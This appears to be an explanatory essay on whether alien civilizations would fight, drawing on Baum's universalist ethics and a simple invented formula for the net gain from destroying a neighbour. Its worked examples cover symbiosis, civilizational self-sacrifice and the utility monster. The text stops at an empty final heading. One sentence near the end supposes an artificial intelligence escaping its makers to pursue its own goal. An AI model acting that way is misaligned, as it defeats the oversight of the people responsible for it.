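# How shared resources, symbiosis and indifference decide whether two civilizations come into conflict

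## When one civilization has a reason to destroy another

Whether extraterrestrials would be friendly or hostile to another civilization depends partly on whether the two need the same things and whether either benefits from the other's presence, which are more basic than temperament. People have written about meetings between civilizations from different worlds since at least H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), and scientists have discussed them for more than half a century, mostly asking whether the extraterrestrials would be friendly. No one has found a second civilization, so every claim about such meetings rests on argument, models or comparison with life on Earth.

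Two neighbouring civilizations might orbit the same star but need different resources. One might live in the atmosphere of a gas giant, a planet like Jupiter that consists mostly of hydrogen and helium, and get its food, fuel and building material from the hydrogen. The other might live on a small rocky planet and depend on liquid water and metals. Neither would gain a planet it could use by destroying the other. Water does contain hydrogen, but a civilization with a gas giant to live on would hardly need to take more from its neighbour's seas. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, briefly mention a society that "eats only hydrogen", although their point is that humanity might learn nothing practical from it.

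Suppose instead that the first civilization also lives on a rocky planet and is running short of metals that its neighbour's planet has. It now has a motive for conflict, though neither civilization's character has changed.

### What a civilization values

Whether a civilization gains from destroying another depends on what the destroyer wants. Philosophers distinguish intrinsic value, which something has for its own sake, from extrinsic value, which it has because of its relation to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good for people to have what they need, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answers stop at something that is simply good, and that thing has intrinsic value.

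*The Ethics of Outer Space* (Baum, 2016) lists several things that might be valued for their own sake: subjective experience (how life feels to whoever is living it), preference satisfaction (getting what one wants), the flourishing of ecosystems, and lifeless systems such as an untouched planet. A civilization could value any of these, or several at once.

A universalist civilization gives equal weight to the things it values for their own sake, no matter which civilization has them. If it values life, for example, it tries to maximize the total amount of life, no matter whose it is. A selfish civilization values things for their own sake only when they belong to it. Baum and colleagues point out that human ethics is often selfish in this sense, because it counts only human lives and happiness.

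A universalist gives equal weight to equal pleasures but can still value one life above another. Baum, who by 2016 preferred the word "egalitarian" for much the same idea, argues that a chicken's pleasure counts as much as a human's of the same intensity and duration, but that a human life typically contains more of it. A universalist would therefore usually save the human. By the same reasoning, a universalist from another civilization could rank its own people above humans without being biased towards them.

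Selfish value fits poorly with the strictest definition of "intrinsic". The philosopher G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, and "belonging to us" is a relation, not an intrinsic property. But *A Distinction in Value* defends the view that a thing can have value for its own sake because of its relations. A comparison of selfish and universalist civilizations needs this looser sense of "intrinsic".

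### Overlap, symbiosis and indifference

Resource overlap is the share of one civilization's resources that the other could also use. Two civilizations with no overlap, like those on the gas giant and the rocky planet, have disjoint resource use.

Two civilizations that use the same resource compete for it only if it is scarce. The University of Michigan lecture *Competition and Resource Scarcity* defines competition as a case where two species each require a resource that is in short supply. The paper *Multispecies Niche Overlap* describes how ecologists usually establish competition. They first show that the resource is limiting and that going without it harms the organism's fitness, and only then document that the species' use of it overlaps. Two civilizations that both use iron are therefore not competing for it if their region has far more than either can mine.

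*MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on interstellar deterrence, gives two reasons to doubt the common fear that aliens would come to Earth for its materials. Asteroid belts and gas giants may be more attractive sources than the inner planets, and a civilization able to cross interstellar space could probably meet its needs at home with less energy and danger than by raiding another. The argument is plausible for a civilization that still has room in its own system but weaker, as the paper acknowledges, for one that has filled its system and keeps growing.

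Writers on contact between civilizations generally use "symbiosis" to mean mutualism, a relation in which each side is better off because the other exists. Biologists now use the word more broadly. *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses* recounts that Anton de Bary defined it in 1878 as the living together of unlike organisms, and that after a long dispute the textbooks settled on a sense that includes parasites. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* lists mutualism as one of three standard kinds, along with commensalism, where one partner gains and the other neither gains nor loses, and parasitism, where one gains at the other's expense.

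In mutual indifference, neither civilization gains or loses from the other's existence. *Xenology*, a textbook on extraterrestrial life, marks this case with a pair of zeros, and *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter* (Baum, 2010) lists it as a possible outcome under the name "mutual neglect".

Early writers tended to overlook indifference. In *Interplanetary Man?*, a lecture to the British Interplanetary Society, the novelist Olaf Stapledon (1948) argued that if humans met intelligent beings elsewhere in the solar system, the result would be either "wars between the worlds" or co-operation. War would end in human ruin or in the exploitation of the conquered races. Co-operation might even become a "mutually profitable symbiosis", which he thought extremely unlikely unless humanity first united. He expected war for reasons more political than material, because rival empires would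 carry their quarrels to other planets and destroy the inhabitants along the way.

Crawford (2012), in *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, extends the same choice from the solar system to the galaxy and adds a third possibility, a cold-war stand-off caused by fear or incomprehension, though he doubts it would last. Neither he nor Stapledon lists indifference, but Stapledon came close in a digression about imagined flame-like organisms in the sun that live on the energy of disintegrating atoms. Their needs would have had very little in common with human needs, but Stapledon dropped the idea because humans could never reach them.

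### A test for the net gain from destruction

A single formula can bring these ideas together. It is a simplification made for comparing cases, and it does not come from any of the works named above. Call the civilization that is considering an attack the attacker. Its net gain from destruction, the value it expects to add by removing the other after all losses and costs, is

G = (a − b)R − D − S − C

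where

- R is the amount of the shared resource that the other civilization now uses;
- a is the attacker's efficiency, the intrinsic value it produces from one unit of that resource;
- b is the other's efficiency, by the attacker's own measure of value;
- D is the value the other makes from resources the attacker cannot use;
- S is the value of the exchange between them, which would end;
- C is the cost of the attack, including the attacker's own losses and the chance of failure.

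The formula compares the value produced while the other civilization exists with the value produced after it is destroyed. While it exists, the other civilization makes bR from the shared resource and D from everything else, and exchange adds S. After its destruction, the attacker makes aR from the seized resource, but D and S are lost and the attack uses up C. G is the second total minus the first, and the attacker has a reason to attack only if G is positive. If the attacker could get the same material more easily elsewhere, seizing the neighbour's supply adds nothing, and R should count as zero.

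If the two civilizations use none of the same resources, R is zero and the first term vanishes, leaving G = −D − S − C. As long as D, S and C are not negative, G cannot be positive, however powerful the attacker is and however efficiently it uses its own resources. Even if the hydrogen-users were a million years ahead of the water-users, they would gain nothing by destroying them.

The attacker's ethics matter once the two civilizations' resources overlap. A universalist must subtract what the other already makes from the shared resource, so it gains from taking that resource only if it is more efficient (a > b). Attacking is then worthwhile only if the improvement, (a − b)R, exceeds D + S + C. A selfish attacker gives no weight to what the other makes for itself, so b and D are set to zero and the formula becomes aR − S − C.

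Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Let a = 3, b = 2, D = 50, S = 20 and C = 40, and let R vary:

| Shared resource R | G for a universalist | G for a selfish civilization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −110 | −60 |
| 50 | −60 | 90 |
| 150 | 40 | 390 |

Here the selfish civilization has a reason to attack once R exceeds 20 units, and the universalist once R exceeds 110. If the universalist were the less efficient side, no amount of overlap would give it a reason to attack. The selfish civilization's threshold would actually be a little lower than the table shows, because it would count only its own side of the exchange and so put S lower.

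The attacker's own measure of value matters a good deal, though. A universalist that values only flourishing ecosystems, for example, may see no value in a neighbour's cities and music. It will then also set b and D near zero and be about as ready to attack as a selfish civilization. Baum and colleagues point out that even universalists that value life might destroy humanity to support more lives with the same resources. Impartiality protects a neighbour only to the extent that the neighbour produces something the universalist values, and produces it well.

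The size of S is open to dispute. *MAD with Aliens?* appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything, because each can specialize in what it gives up least to make. On that view, even a very backward neighbour is worth keeping. Baum doubts this, writing that humans should not count on trading with a far more advanced civilization any more than chickens can count on trading with humans. Comparative advantage shows that gains exist where exchange is possible, but exchange between such unequal civilizations may not be. Distance adds to the difficulty, since the gain has to exceed the resources spent carrying goods or messages between worlds.

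The difference that keeps the two imagined neighbours from competing also gives them little to exchange. The hydrogen-users have no use for metals, the water-users have all the hydrogen they need, and the two may be too different to understand each other's messages. A low R may often go with a low S, which would make indifference more likely than symbiosis.

Two civilizations that use different resources may still come into conflict for three reasons. First, the attacker may regard what the other civilization produces as harmful, which makes D negative. Baum gives the example of a civilization that values lifeless systems and might destroy all life on Earth for their sake. Second, a civilization that has no use for its neighbour's resources now may need them later, as it grows or learns to use new materials. Third, one side may strike first because it fears an attack. This motive doesn't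 require a shared resource, and the formula has no term for it.

### Why the evidence comes from Earth

We have no second civilization to observe, so the closest substitutes are encounters between species and between human communities. Biologists can put two species in one container, give them the same food or different foods, and count the survivors. This isolates the effect of overlapping resource needs better than a thought experiment can. Human communities, unlike laboratory organisms, hold ethical views, trade with each other, and can foresee an attack.

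Biology mostly provides examples of displacement, in which one side loses resources to the other without necessarily being attacked. An organism that eats its competitor's food has not decided to destroy anyone, and Baum and colleagues warn against attributing intent to species that are not sentient. A laboratory culture therefore can't be used to compare a universalist civilization with a selfish one. Living things on Earth also share a common ancestry and a carbon chemistry, so even very different species have more needs in common than the hydrogen-users and the water-users do.

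Human history raises a similar problem, because all human groups need food, water and land. Baum and colleagues quote the geographer Jared Diamond, who warned that extraterrestrials might kill, displace or enslave us, as humans have done to unfamiliar peoples and apes. In many of those encounters the stronger side could use the weaker side's land or labour, but it is uncertain whether civilizations from different worlds could do the same. Human examples can also make peace seem too likely. Baum and colleagues argue that universalism goes with peace among humans because human populations are so alike that conflict lowers happiness for nearly everyone. Nobody knows whether that would hold between humans and extraterrestrials.

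*Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) takes the biological comparison furthest. It argues that all life in the cosmos has presumably evolved to compete for resources that sometimes run short, so a species that controls a great deal of them has probably kept a strong urge to live and multiply. The paper presents this as a best guess from life on Earth, which is only one planet, and allows that enlightened self-interest might still prevail. Even if the guess is right, it doesn't tell us which resources a civilization would want. Hydrogen-users with a strong urge to multiply would want more hydrogen. They would become dangerous to the water-users if their growth exhausted the gas giant and drove them to learn to use other resources.

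## Baum's analysis of an encounter with a universalist civilization

In a 2010 article in *Acta Astronautica*, Baum argued that people who debated whether extraterrestrials would be friendly had overlooked the ethics of the two civilizations. Relative strength decides the outcome when both civilizations want to win, but a universalist civilization may not want to. It may prefer to leave the other alone, or even to give up its own existence.

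According to Baum, the outcome depends on whether the civilizations use the same resources to produce what they value, whether they value the same things, whether they are equally efficient at producing them, and whether one can destroy the other. He names five possible outcomes. The civilizations may fight to win, neglect each other, or cooperate in a symbiosis. One may sacrifice itself, or both may race to commit suicide first.

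In his summary of the article, Baum lists the factors and the outcomes but does not say which combination leads to which outcome. The matching below is a reconstruction based on the formula for G, the net gain from destruction, and Baum may have set some of the boundaries between outcomes differently. He did state the conditions for the suicide race in his 2016 chapter on the ethics of outer space, where he credits the idea to the 2010 article.

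### From four factors to five outcomes

If the two civilizations use different resources, neither normally gains by destroying the other, and the remaining factors make little difference. They form a symbiosis if they gain more from exchange than they lose by it, and otherwise ignore each other.

Suppose instead that the two civilizations need the same scarce resource, and that both are universalist and value the same thing, say happiness. Both then want to maximize the same total, so they rank all outcomes in the same order. If they are equally efficient at producing it, the total is the same whichever of them holds the resource, and a war would only waste some of the resource. If one is more efficient, both would prefer that it have the resource, and the other would give way. They could still disagree about which one is more efficient.

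Different values complicate this because each civilization now has two efficiencies, one for each thing valued. Suppose one civilization values happiness, the other values flourishing ecosystems, and each produces some of both. If each is better at producing what it values, both want the whole resource and they fight. If one is better at producing both, they each want that civilization to have the resource, even though they disagree about what is good. If each is better at producing what the other values, both want to hand the resource over, which leads to the suicide race.

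The power to destroy another civilization matters mainly in a fight. If only one civilization has it, that one wins. If neither has it, each would lose more than it gained by attacking, so both do better to leave each other alone. Such power isn't needed when two universalist civilizations agree that one of them should give way, or when a civilization wants to end its own existence.

A universalist civilization may also meet a selfish one, which wants the resource even if it would use it inefficiently. The universalist has a reason to resist only if it would use the resource more efficiently than the selfish civilization. If the selfish civilization is more efficient, the universalist should let it take the resource, because the happiness of selfish beings counts as much as anyone else's.

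The table gives the reconstructed outcomes. Both civilizations are universalist except in the last two rows, and any shared resource is scarce. In the rows with a fight or a sacrifice, the other losses are too small to reverse the outcome.

| Resources | Values | Efficiency | Outcome | Role of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same or different | Any | Symbiosis if exchange pays, otherwise mutual neglect | None |
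| Same | Same | Equal | Symbiosis if exchange pays, otherwise mutual neglect | None |
| Same | Same | Unequal | The less efficient side gives way, in the extreme by sacrificing itself | Matters only if they disagree about who is more efficient |
| Same | Different | One side is better at producing both things | The other side gives way, in the extreme by sacrificing itself | Matters only if they disagree about who is more efficient |
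| Same | Different | Each is better at what it values itself | Fight to win | Decides the winner; if neither can win, mutual neglect |
| Same | Different | Each is better at what the other values | Race to commit suicide | Each needs only the power to destroy itself |
| Same | One universalist, one selfish | The universalist is more efficient | Fight to win | Decides the winner |
| Same | One universalist, one selfish | The selfish side is more efficient | The universalist gives way | None |

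### Destroying the other civilization or taking over its resources

Take a universalist that is considering an attack, with R = 100, a = 3, b = 2, D = 40, S = 30 and C = 20. It would produce 300 units of value from the shared resource, where the other civilization now produces 200, a gain of 100. Destroying the other loses the 40 units that it makes from its separate resources and the 30 that come from exchange, and the attack costs 20. So

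G = (3 − 2) × 100 − 40 − 30 − 20 = 10

and destruction pays. If exchange is worth 50 instead of 30, G falls to −10 and destruction no longer pays. A small error about efficiency matters just as much: if a is really 2.9, G is zero.

The universalist could instead take over the shared resource and leave the other civilization alive. It would still gain 100 units, without losing the 40 from the other's separate resources or the 30 from exchange. Carrying out the transfer, including guarding against revenge, uses up T units, so this option is worth 100 − T, compared with 10 for destruction. The universalist therefore prefers transfer when T is below 90, or in general when T is less than D + S + C.

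A selfish civilization might also prefer to take the resource and spare its neighbour, but it has less reason to, because it gives no weight to what the neighbour makes for itself. With the same numbers, destruction is worth 250 to it and transfer is worth 300 − T, so it spares the neighbour only if T is below 50.

Transfer is possible only if the other civilization can survive without what it loses. If it needs 30 of its 100 units to survive, the universalist can take the remaining 70, and still prefers this to destruction if T is below 60. If the civilization needs all 100, taking them kills it, so transfer is no longer an alternative to destruction.

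The universalist may not need to take the resource. It doesn't mind who holds the resource, so it gains just as much by teaching the other civilization to use it equally well. Raising b from 2 to 3 adds 100 units of value, the same as a complete transfer. This works where efficiency comes from knowledge or technology, but not where one kind of creature is capable of more happiness than the other, which is the case Baum uses when he discusses self-sacrifice.

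All of this depends on the universalist seeing some value in what its neighbour produces. If it values only flourishing ecosystems and its neighbour has none, b and D are both zero, and G rises from 10 to

(3 − 0) × 100 − 0 − 30 − 20 = 250

which is what a selfish civilization would get. Baum gives the example of extraterrestrials who destroy humanity in order to restore Earth's ecosystems or to install others. He adds that a universalist might also just leave humanity alone, for example because it values nothing about humanity and helping would not be worth the effort.

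A civilization that treats its neighbour as worthless could be making a mistake by its own standards. Baum makes a similar point about the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants people to stop having children so that Earth's biosphere can recover. He replies that humans might one day carry ecosystems to other planets, so anyone who values ecosystems wherever they occur has a reason to want humans to survive. Extraterrestrials who valued ecosystems would have to consider the same possibility before setting b and D to zero.

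### Giving way and the race to commit suicide

Suppose the efficiencies are reversed, so that the universalist produces 2 units of value from each unit of resource and the other civilization produces 3. An attack would then make things much worse, with G = (2 − 3) × 100 − 40 − 30 − 20 = −190. If the universalist itself holds 100 units of the shared resource, it should hand them over, because this would raise the total value by 100 before costs. That gain is as good a reason to give the units up as it was to take them in the first example.

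A less efficient universalist civilization could also have a reason to sacrifice itself. Suppose the 40 units are now what it makes from resources that only it can use. If it sacrificed itself, the total would rise by (3 − 2) × 100 − 40 − 30 − 20 = 10. The cost would probably be lower than 20 because nobody would resist, so its reason to sacrifice itself would be slightly stronger than the more efficient civilization's reason to attack. Handing over the resource and surviving would still be better than either. A universalist should sacrifice itself only if its survival uses up what the other civilization needs and it can't free the resource in any other way.

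The suicide race requires two universalist civilizations with different values. In Baum's example, humanity values subjective experience and learns that the extraterrestrials are capable of much better experience than humans are. The extraterrestrials value flourishing ecosystems and conclude that humans are better at maintaining them. Each civilization then wants to destroy itself to make room for the other.

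An example with invented numbers shows why this would be a race. Each civilization holds 100 units of a shared resource, and if one dies, the other gets its share. From each unit of the resource, humans produce 2 units of happiness and 3 of ecosystem flourishing, while the extraterrestrials produce 3 of happiness and 2 of ecosystem flourishing.

| Who survives | Happiness (what humans value) | Ecosystem flourishing (what the extraterrestrials value) |
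|---|---|---|
| Both | 500 | 500 |
| Only humans | 400 | 600 |
| Only the extraterrestrials | 600 | 400 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Humans want as much happiness as possible, so they would most like to die and leave the extraterrestrials everything. The extraterrestrials would most like to die and leave humans everything. Whichever civilization dies first gets its way, because the survivor then has to stay alive or there would be no happiness and no ecosystems.

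Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each hopes the other will swerve, and both die if neither does. Here, committing suicide corresponds to driving straight.

If each civilization has an even chance of going first, each can expect 500 on average by its own measure, the same as if both stayed alive. Any chance that both die makes the race worse than staying alive. Two civilizations that understood this would agree to live, but they might struggle to trust each other over interstellar distances. Baum and colleagues point out that an exchange of messages with a planet 50 light years away takes 100 years. One civilization could be gone for 50 years before the other found out, and by then the other might have killed itself too.

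Baum admits that the race may sound absurd, but he calls it a particular case of sacrifice for the greater good. A more serious doubt is whether the conditions for it would ever occur together. A civilization has usually had a long time to get good at what it values, whether that is looking after ecosystems or being happy. For a race to start, each civilization would have to be worse at what it values most than the other, which values something else.

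### The utility monster

Philosophers discussed the problem of giving way to a more efficient being long before Baum applied it to extraterrestrials. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a creature that always gains far more happiness from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarians, who want to maximize total happiness, would apparently have to give the monster everything, including themselves. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, and it applies to any universalist ethics that adds up value in the same way.

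In the formula, the monster is a civilization with a very high a. If a is 300 in the first example and everything else stays the same, G is 29,710, so the other civilization would have to make nearly 30,000 units of value from its separate resources to be worth sparing.

Baum argues that the thought experiment is more than hypothetical if humanity might meet extraterrestrials. He connects it to how humans treat animals and does not offer it as a refutation of universalism. He asks whether people who condone eating other species because humans are superior would also condone superior extraterrestrials eating humans. Anyone who says no must either justify eating animals in some other way or stop eating them.

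The formula exaggerates the monster problem in one respect, because it treats efficiency as constant. People generally gain less from a further unit of something when they already have plenty of it, and civilizations may be similar. Suppose that the more efficient civilization produces 3 units of value from the first unit it takes over, but that its efficiency falls by 0.02 with each further unit. After 50 units its efficiency has fallen to 2, which equals the other civilization's, so there is no reason to take more. Taking 50 units gains 25 units of value, but taking all 100 gains nothing because the losses on the second 50 cancel the gains on the first. Destroying the other civilization then gives G = −90.

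A universalist with diminishing returns would therefore divide the resource. Nozick's utility monster is an exception by definition, since it always gains more than the others lose. It is an open question whether any real civilization could be like that. A civilization that kept using new resources to create happy individuals might come close, because each individual would start with nothing.

### Baum's case for equal weighting

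In 2016 Baum defended the premises behind these conclusions, while warning that his arguments were probably too brief to convince many people. He starts from consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences. He argues that if torturing one person would spare many others from torture, an absolute ban on torture would lead to more of it. He gives the same reply to people who appeal to virtue, saying that refusing to torture may look virtuous but that this doesn't excuse the worse outcome.

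Baum then argues against giving extra weight to one's own species. Nobody chose which species to be born into, so species is an arbitrary reason to favour anyone, and humans who favour humans are probably biased. He says the same about place and time. Some philosophers object that people have special duties to those closer to them. Baum answers that he might carry his neighbour's groceries but not those of someone in another city, because he can do more good nearby, not because the neighbour matters more.

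Baum's reason for helping those nearby works for groceries, where the stranger in another city loses little. It is less useful in an encounter, where humanity may hold resources that another civilization could use better and may be able to hand them over. In that case the reason no longer applies, and anyone who still feels that humanity should come first needs a different one.

Baum cautiously concludes from these premises that the results might be better if humanity deferred to more advanced extraterrestrials, or even committed "some form of civilizational suicide", so that they had more room to expand. Any extraterrestrials able to make contact are likely to be far older and more advanced than humanity. He does not suggest preparing for this. He advises preventing catastrophes that could end human civilization, and delaying powerful, long-lasting messages to extraterrestrials until people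 have studied whether contact would do more good than harm.

Humanity could make room for another civilization without dying out. Baum notes that Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's radiation, and that the sun is one of a great many stars. If it kept Earth but gave up expanding further, humanity would leave nearly everything that an expanding civilization could want.

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose a division of this kind, although they are mainly concerned with superior beings that humans might create with advanced technology. They ask whether humans should let beings that were superior in every morally relevant way replace them, if this meant that everyone died. They propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and turning the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. The Milky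 Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so even setting aside the whole solar system would give up very little. They also consider preserving inhabited worlds elsewhere, which would give extraterrestrials the same protection. They think the case for dividing the cosmos is strong, but admit they can't definitively reject the argument for converting Earth as well.

In the formula, preservation adds a value that does not depend on what a civilization produces. If preserving the other civilization is worth 100 units, G in the first example falls from 10 to −90. But if this value is finite, a large enough resource or an efficient enough rival will outweigh it, which is why some critics of Baum's reasoning would rather not add up values at all.

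### Rights, loyalty and measurement

People who believe in rights object to the calculation itself. They hold that the right not to be killed rules out killing even when G is positive, so it is not just another quantity to subtract along with D and S.

Speaking of Research, a group that defends the use of animals in science, applies a view of this kind in *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), which considers whether an advanced species called the Gorgons might experiment on humans. It concludes that moral Gorgons would not, because all moral agents, meaning beings that can reason about right and wrong, have equal standing however well they reason. It adds that human writers have already invented the "prime directive", a science fiction rule against interfering with less developed cultures, so a more rational species should be able to reach the same conclusion.

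This would protect humans from a utility monster that accepted the principle. But the fact that humans thought of the prime directive does not show that every advanced species would adopt it, and a universalist civilization like the one Baum describes is also moral by its own standards. A right to life also rules out destruction better than it rules out the transfer of resources, so it doesn't settle who should have an unused asteroid belt.

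Rights also bear on self-sacrifice. Baum compares civilizational suicide with sacrifice for the greater good, but people who sacrifice their own lives agree to do so, and a whole civilization is unlikely to agree. Baum and colleagues expect that humanity might be fiercely divided over whether to respond to extraterrestrials peacefully or with force, and it would surely be at least as divided over whether to die for them. A government that ended humanity to benefit another civilization would kill everyone who objected. Baum and Owe recognize the intuition that it is unfair and too demanding to ask people to cause the deaths of their friends and families, even for something better.

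The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans more directly in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". Some philosophers had attacked this loyalty as a prejudice similar to racism or sexism. As described on the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, Williams replies that their view involves "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". The universe does not care whether humans or extraterrestrials have its resources. People do the valuing, and Williams thought they could do it as humans. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* quote his view that humans "as such have a claim on our attention and care" in a way that other animals do not. He thought that if aliens attacked Earth, the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

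Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against criticisms by the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. One of Savulescu's criticisms is that Williams ignores the arbitrariness of species membership, and this arbitrariness is also Baum's main argument. A defender of Williams can answer that the family someone is born into is just as arbitrary, yet most people think parents may put their own children first. Baum's side can point to race, which is also an accident of birth and which most people now reject as a reason for preference. Much of the disagreement is about whether belonging to a species is more like belonging to a family or to a race.

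The formula can include loyalty as an extra weight on the value one's own side produces. In the reversed example, humans produce 2 units of value from each unit of resource and the extraterrestrials produce 3, so any weight above 1.5 removes the reason to hand the resource over. Against a utility monster that produces 300, the weight would have to be above 150. Moderate loyalty would therefore justify keeping the resource from somewhat more efficient extraterrestrials, but not from a utility monster.

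The same weight can also justify aggression. If humans count their own value double, the 2 units they produce count as 4, more than the extraterrestrials' 3. This gives humans a reason to seize the extraterrestrials' share of the resource, even though humans use it less efficiently. People who cite special duties as grounds for refusing self-sacrifice still need another principle, such as rights, to rule out attacking a neighbour.

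Even someone who accepts Baum's ethics may doubt that anyone could compare efficiencies well enough to act on the result. There is no agreed way to compare a human's happiness with a chicken's, let alone with that of a being whose body and mind work on different principles. Baum infers that extraterrestrial civilizations are probably better than humans at enjoying good experiences and satisfying preferences because they are likely to be much older. Age is a good reason to expect better technology but a weaker reason to expect happier lives, since a civilization could have spent its extra million years on something else.

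Moral superiority also does not automatically lead to deference. *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing* (2022) argues that humans have a duty to search for extraterrestrials who might be morally superior to them. The argument resembles some that philosophers use in debates about improving human morality. If such beings exist, humans might do more good by learning from them than by making way for them.

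Humans might also have to rely on what the extraterrestrials said about themselves. Baum warns that humanity would need to learn their ethics and avoid being misled by false information. A selfish civilization that knew humans might surrender to happier beings would have good reason to exaggerate its happiness.

In the reversed example, humanity would need to be nearly certain of the extraterrestrials' claims to justify sacrificing itself. Let p be the probability that they produce 3 units of value from each unit of resource, and suppose that otherwise they produce nothing. If humanity sacrifices itself, the expected gain is 300p. The loss is 290, made up of 200 from the shared resource, 40 from humanity's separate resources, 30 from exchange and 20 in costs. The sacrifice is therefore worthwhile only if p is above about 0.97. If humanity hands over the shared resource but survives, it gives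 up 200 before costs, and p has to be above two-thirds. It could also hand the resource over a little at a time and stop if the claims turned out to be false.

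## Indifferent and protective civilizations in the 2011 contact scenarios

In their 2011 paper, Baum and colleagues collected many scenarios for contact between humanity and extraterrestrials. In several of them, the extraterrestrials want nothing that humanity has. Some of these encounters end peacefully, but others end with humanity destroyed.

The paper sorts the scenarios by whether contact would be beneficial, neutral or harmful to humanity, and divides the harmful ones into intentional and unintentional. It doesn't estimate how likely the scenarios are or how large the benefits and harms would be. Most numerous are the harmful scenarios, but Baum and colleagues warn that this doesn't make harm likely. They also leave out the effects on the extraterrestrials, so "neutral" means only that humanity is as well off with contact as without it. Mutual indifference would require the same to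 be true of the extraterrestrials.

Most of the 2011 contact scenarios can be interpreted using the formula for the net gain from destruction, G = (a − b)R − D − S − C. When the two sides share no resource, G depends only on D (what the other civilization makes from its own resources), S (exchange) and C (the cost of an attack).

### Neighbours with nothing to gain

In one neutral scenario, astronomers decode stray radio signals from a distant planet and find old television shows and obscure military transmissions. The public soon loses interest. The hydrogen-eaters on a gas giant are a similar case, where R is zero and S is close to zero.

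Baum and colleagues count the mere discovery of extraterrestrials as a benefit, perhaps as important as the Copernican revolution, so they need some drawback to make the balance neutral. This benefit adds little to S, however, because humanity makes the discovery once and would keep the knowledge even if the hydrogen-eaters disappeared the next day.

Two forms of life might even share a planet without competing. The paper mentions a "shadow biosphere", life with a different chemistry that exists unnoticed alongside the life we know. It also suggests that an extraterrestrial species brought to Earth might occupy a completely different ecological niche (the conditions and resources a species lives on) and so do no damage. R stays at zero in these cases because the two forms of life have different needs, even though they live in the same place. This condition is hard to meet, because organisms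 with different food may still compete for sunlight or space.

Other extraterrestrials may not want to communicate because they are content on their own planet, prefer spiritual practices to exploration, or find interstellar messages too expensive. Exchange is then zero by choice, and R stays at zero as long as neither side expands into the other's territory. Human expansion could change this, since the paper notes that it might eventually lead to contact with civilizations that stay at home.

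Baum and colleagues describe extraterrestrials who hide in order to watch humanity as temporarily neutral, because they might later help or harm us. These observers must value something about Earth, even if only the chance to study it, and what they do next depends on what they value.

Neutral contact can also be a burden. The paper's example is the film *District 9* (2009), in which a stranded extraterrestrial crew annoys its human hosts and needs their help to survive. Aid that flows only one way makes S negative for a selfish host. If the aid takes 30 units and getting rid of the refugees takes 10, a selfish host saves 20 units by getting rid of them, even if they own nothing it wants. A universalist host would also count the refugees' lives.

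### Harm without a motive

A civilization with no reason to destroy its neighbour may still do so by accident while doing something else.

Suppose a civilization wants to send an expedition to its neighbour's planet, and the expedition has a probability q of wiping the neighbour out. If they share no resources, a universalist civilization would expect to lose q(D + S), and should be willing to spend up to that much on precautions. A selfish civilization would expect to lose only qS. With D = 50, S = 0 and q = 0.1, the universalist would spend up to 5 units on precautions and the selfish civilization would spend nothing. Two selfish civilizations with no shared resources and nothing to trade therefore have no reason to fight or to take precautions against harming each other.

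Disease is the most familiar example. On Earth, diseases carried to new regions have killed enormous numbers of people who had no immunity to them. Baum and colleagues explain that an extraterrestrial disease could be worse. Diseases that are both highly contagious and highly lethal are rare on Earth because they tend to kill off their hosts and then die out. A disease that evolved among other hosts could be mild for them but both highly contagious and highly lethal in humans.

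A pathogen uses its host's body as a resource, and one that evolved separately from life on Earth might be unable to use ours. The difference in chemistry that keeps two civilizations from competing may therefore also protect them from each other's diseases. This protection would be weaker if a disease could infect crops or livestock, because humans could then go hungry even if the disease couldn't infect them.

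An invasive species harms an ecosystem in much the same way. The extraterrestrials may need nothing from Earth, but an organism that arrives with them may need the same soil or sunlight as Earth's plants. Once loose, it can displace those plants whether the visitors are selfish or universalist. Experience with new strains of influenza suggests that a disease would also spread faster than people could find a cure. Baum and colleagues suggest keeping the biospheres apart and learning about extraterrestrial biology by radio before anyone meets.

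Extraterrestrials might also crush humanity during an unrelated manoeuvre. The paper compares this with the species humans have driven to extinction. People would generally have preferred to keep those species, but they often gave priority to something else, and in many cases they didn't know a species existed until it was gone. Universalist ethics helps with the problem of priorities because it counts the victims' interests, but it doesn't help when a civilization doesn't know the victims exist.

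Some accidents could also harm the civilization that causes them. The paper mentions a physics experiment that makes part of the galaxy uninhabitable, self-replicating probes that get out of control, and an artificial intelligence that escapes its benevolent makers and pursues its own goal. With the probes and the artificial intelligence, the risk of conflict depends mainly on whether the machines can use what humanity needs, and little on the makers' own needs and values.

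A civilization could harm humanity without leaving home. Baum and colleagues point out that a message might carry something like a computer virus, or instructions for a device that turns out to be dangerous. Contact with a far more advanced society might also demoralize humanity so badly that human culture collapsed, even if the extraterrestrials were friendly. These harms involve no transfer of resources, and the formula has no term for them.

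In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, extraterrestrials demolish Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass. They have no use for its metals, water or people, but they need its location. The location is therefore the shared resource and R is not zero, which distinguishes this case from the indifference it resembles. Baum and colleagues list it among intentional harms by universalists, assuming that the builders value the bypass, or what it makes possible, wherever it occurs. On that assumption, the destruction is efficiency-based, because the builders think they can make more of the location than humans do.

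Space is large, so the builders could usually go around Earth. Demolishing it therefore saves them at most the effort of a detour. If a detour takes 5 units of effort and demolition takes 10, even builders who care nothing for humans will leave the planet alone. If the detour takes 60, they will demolish Earth, but a universalist that values life there at 200 units will still go around.

### Attacking to protect others

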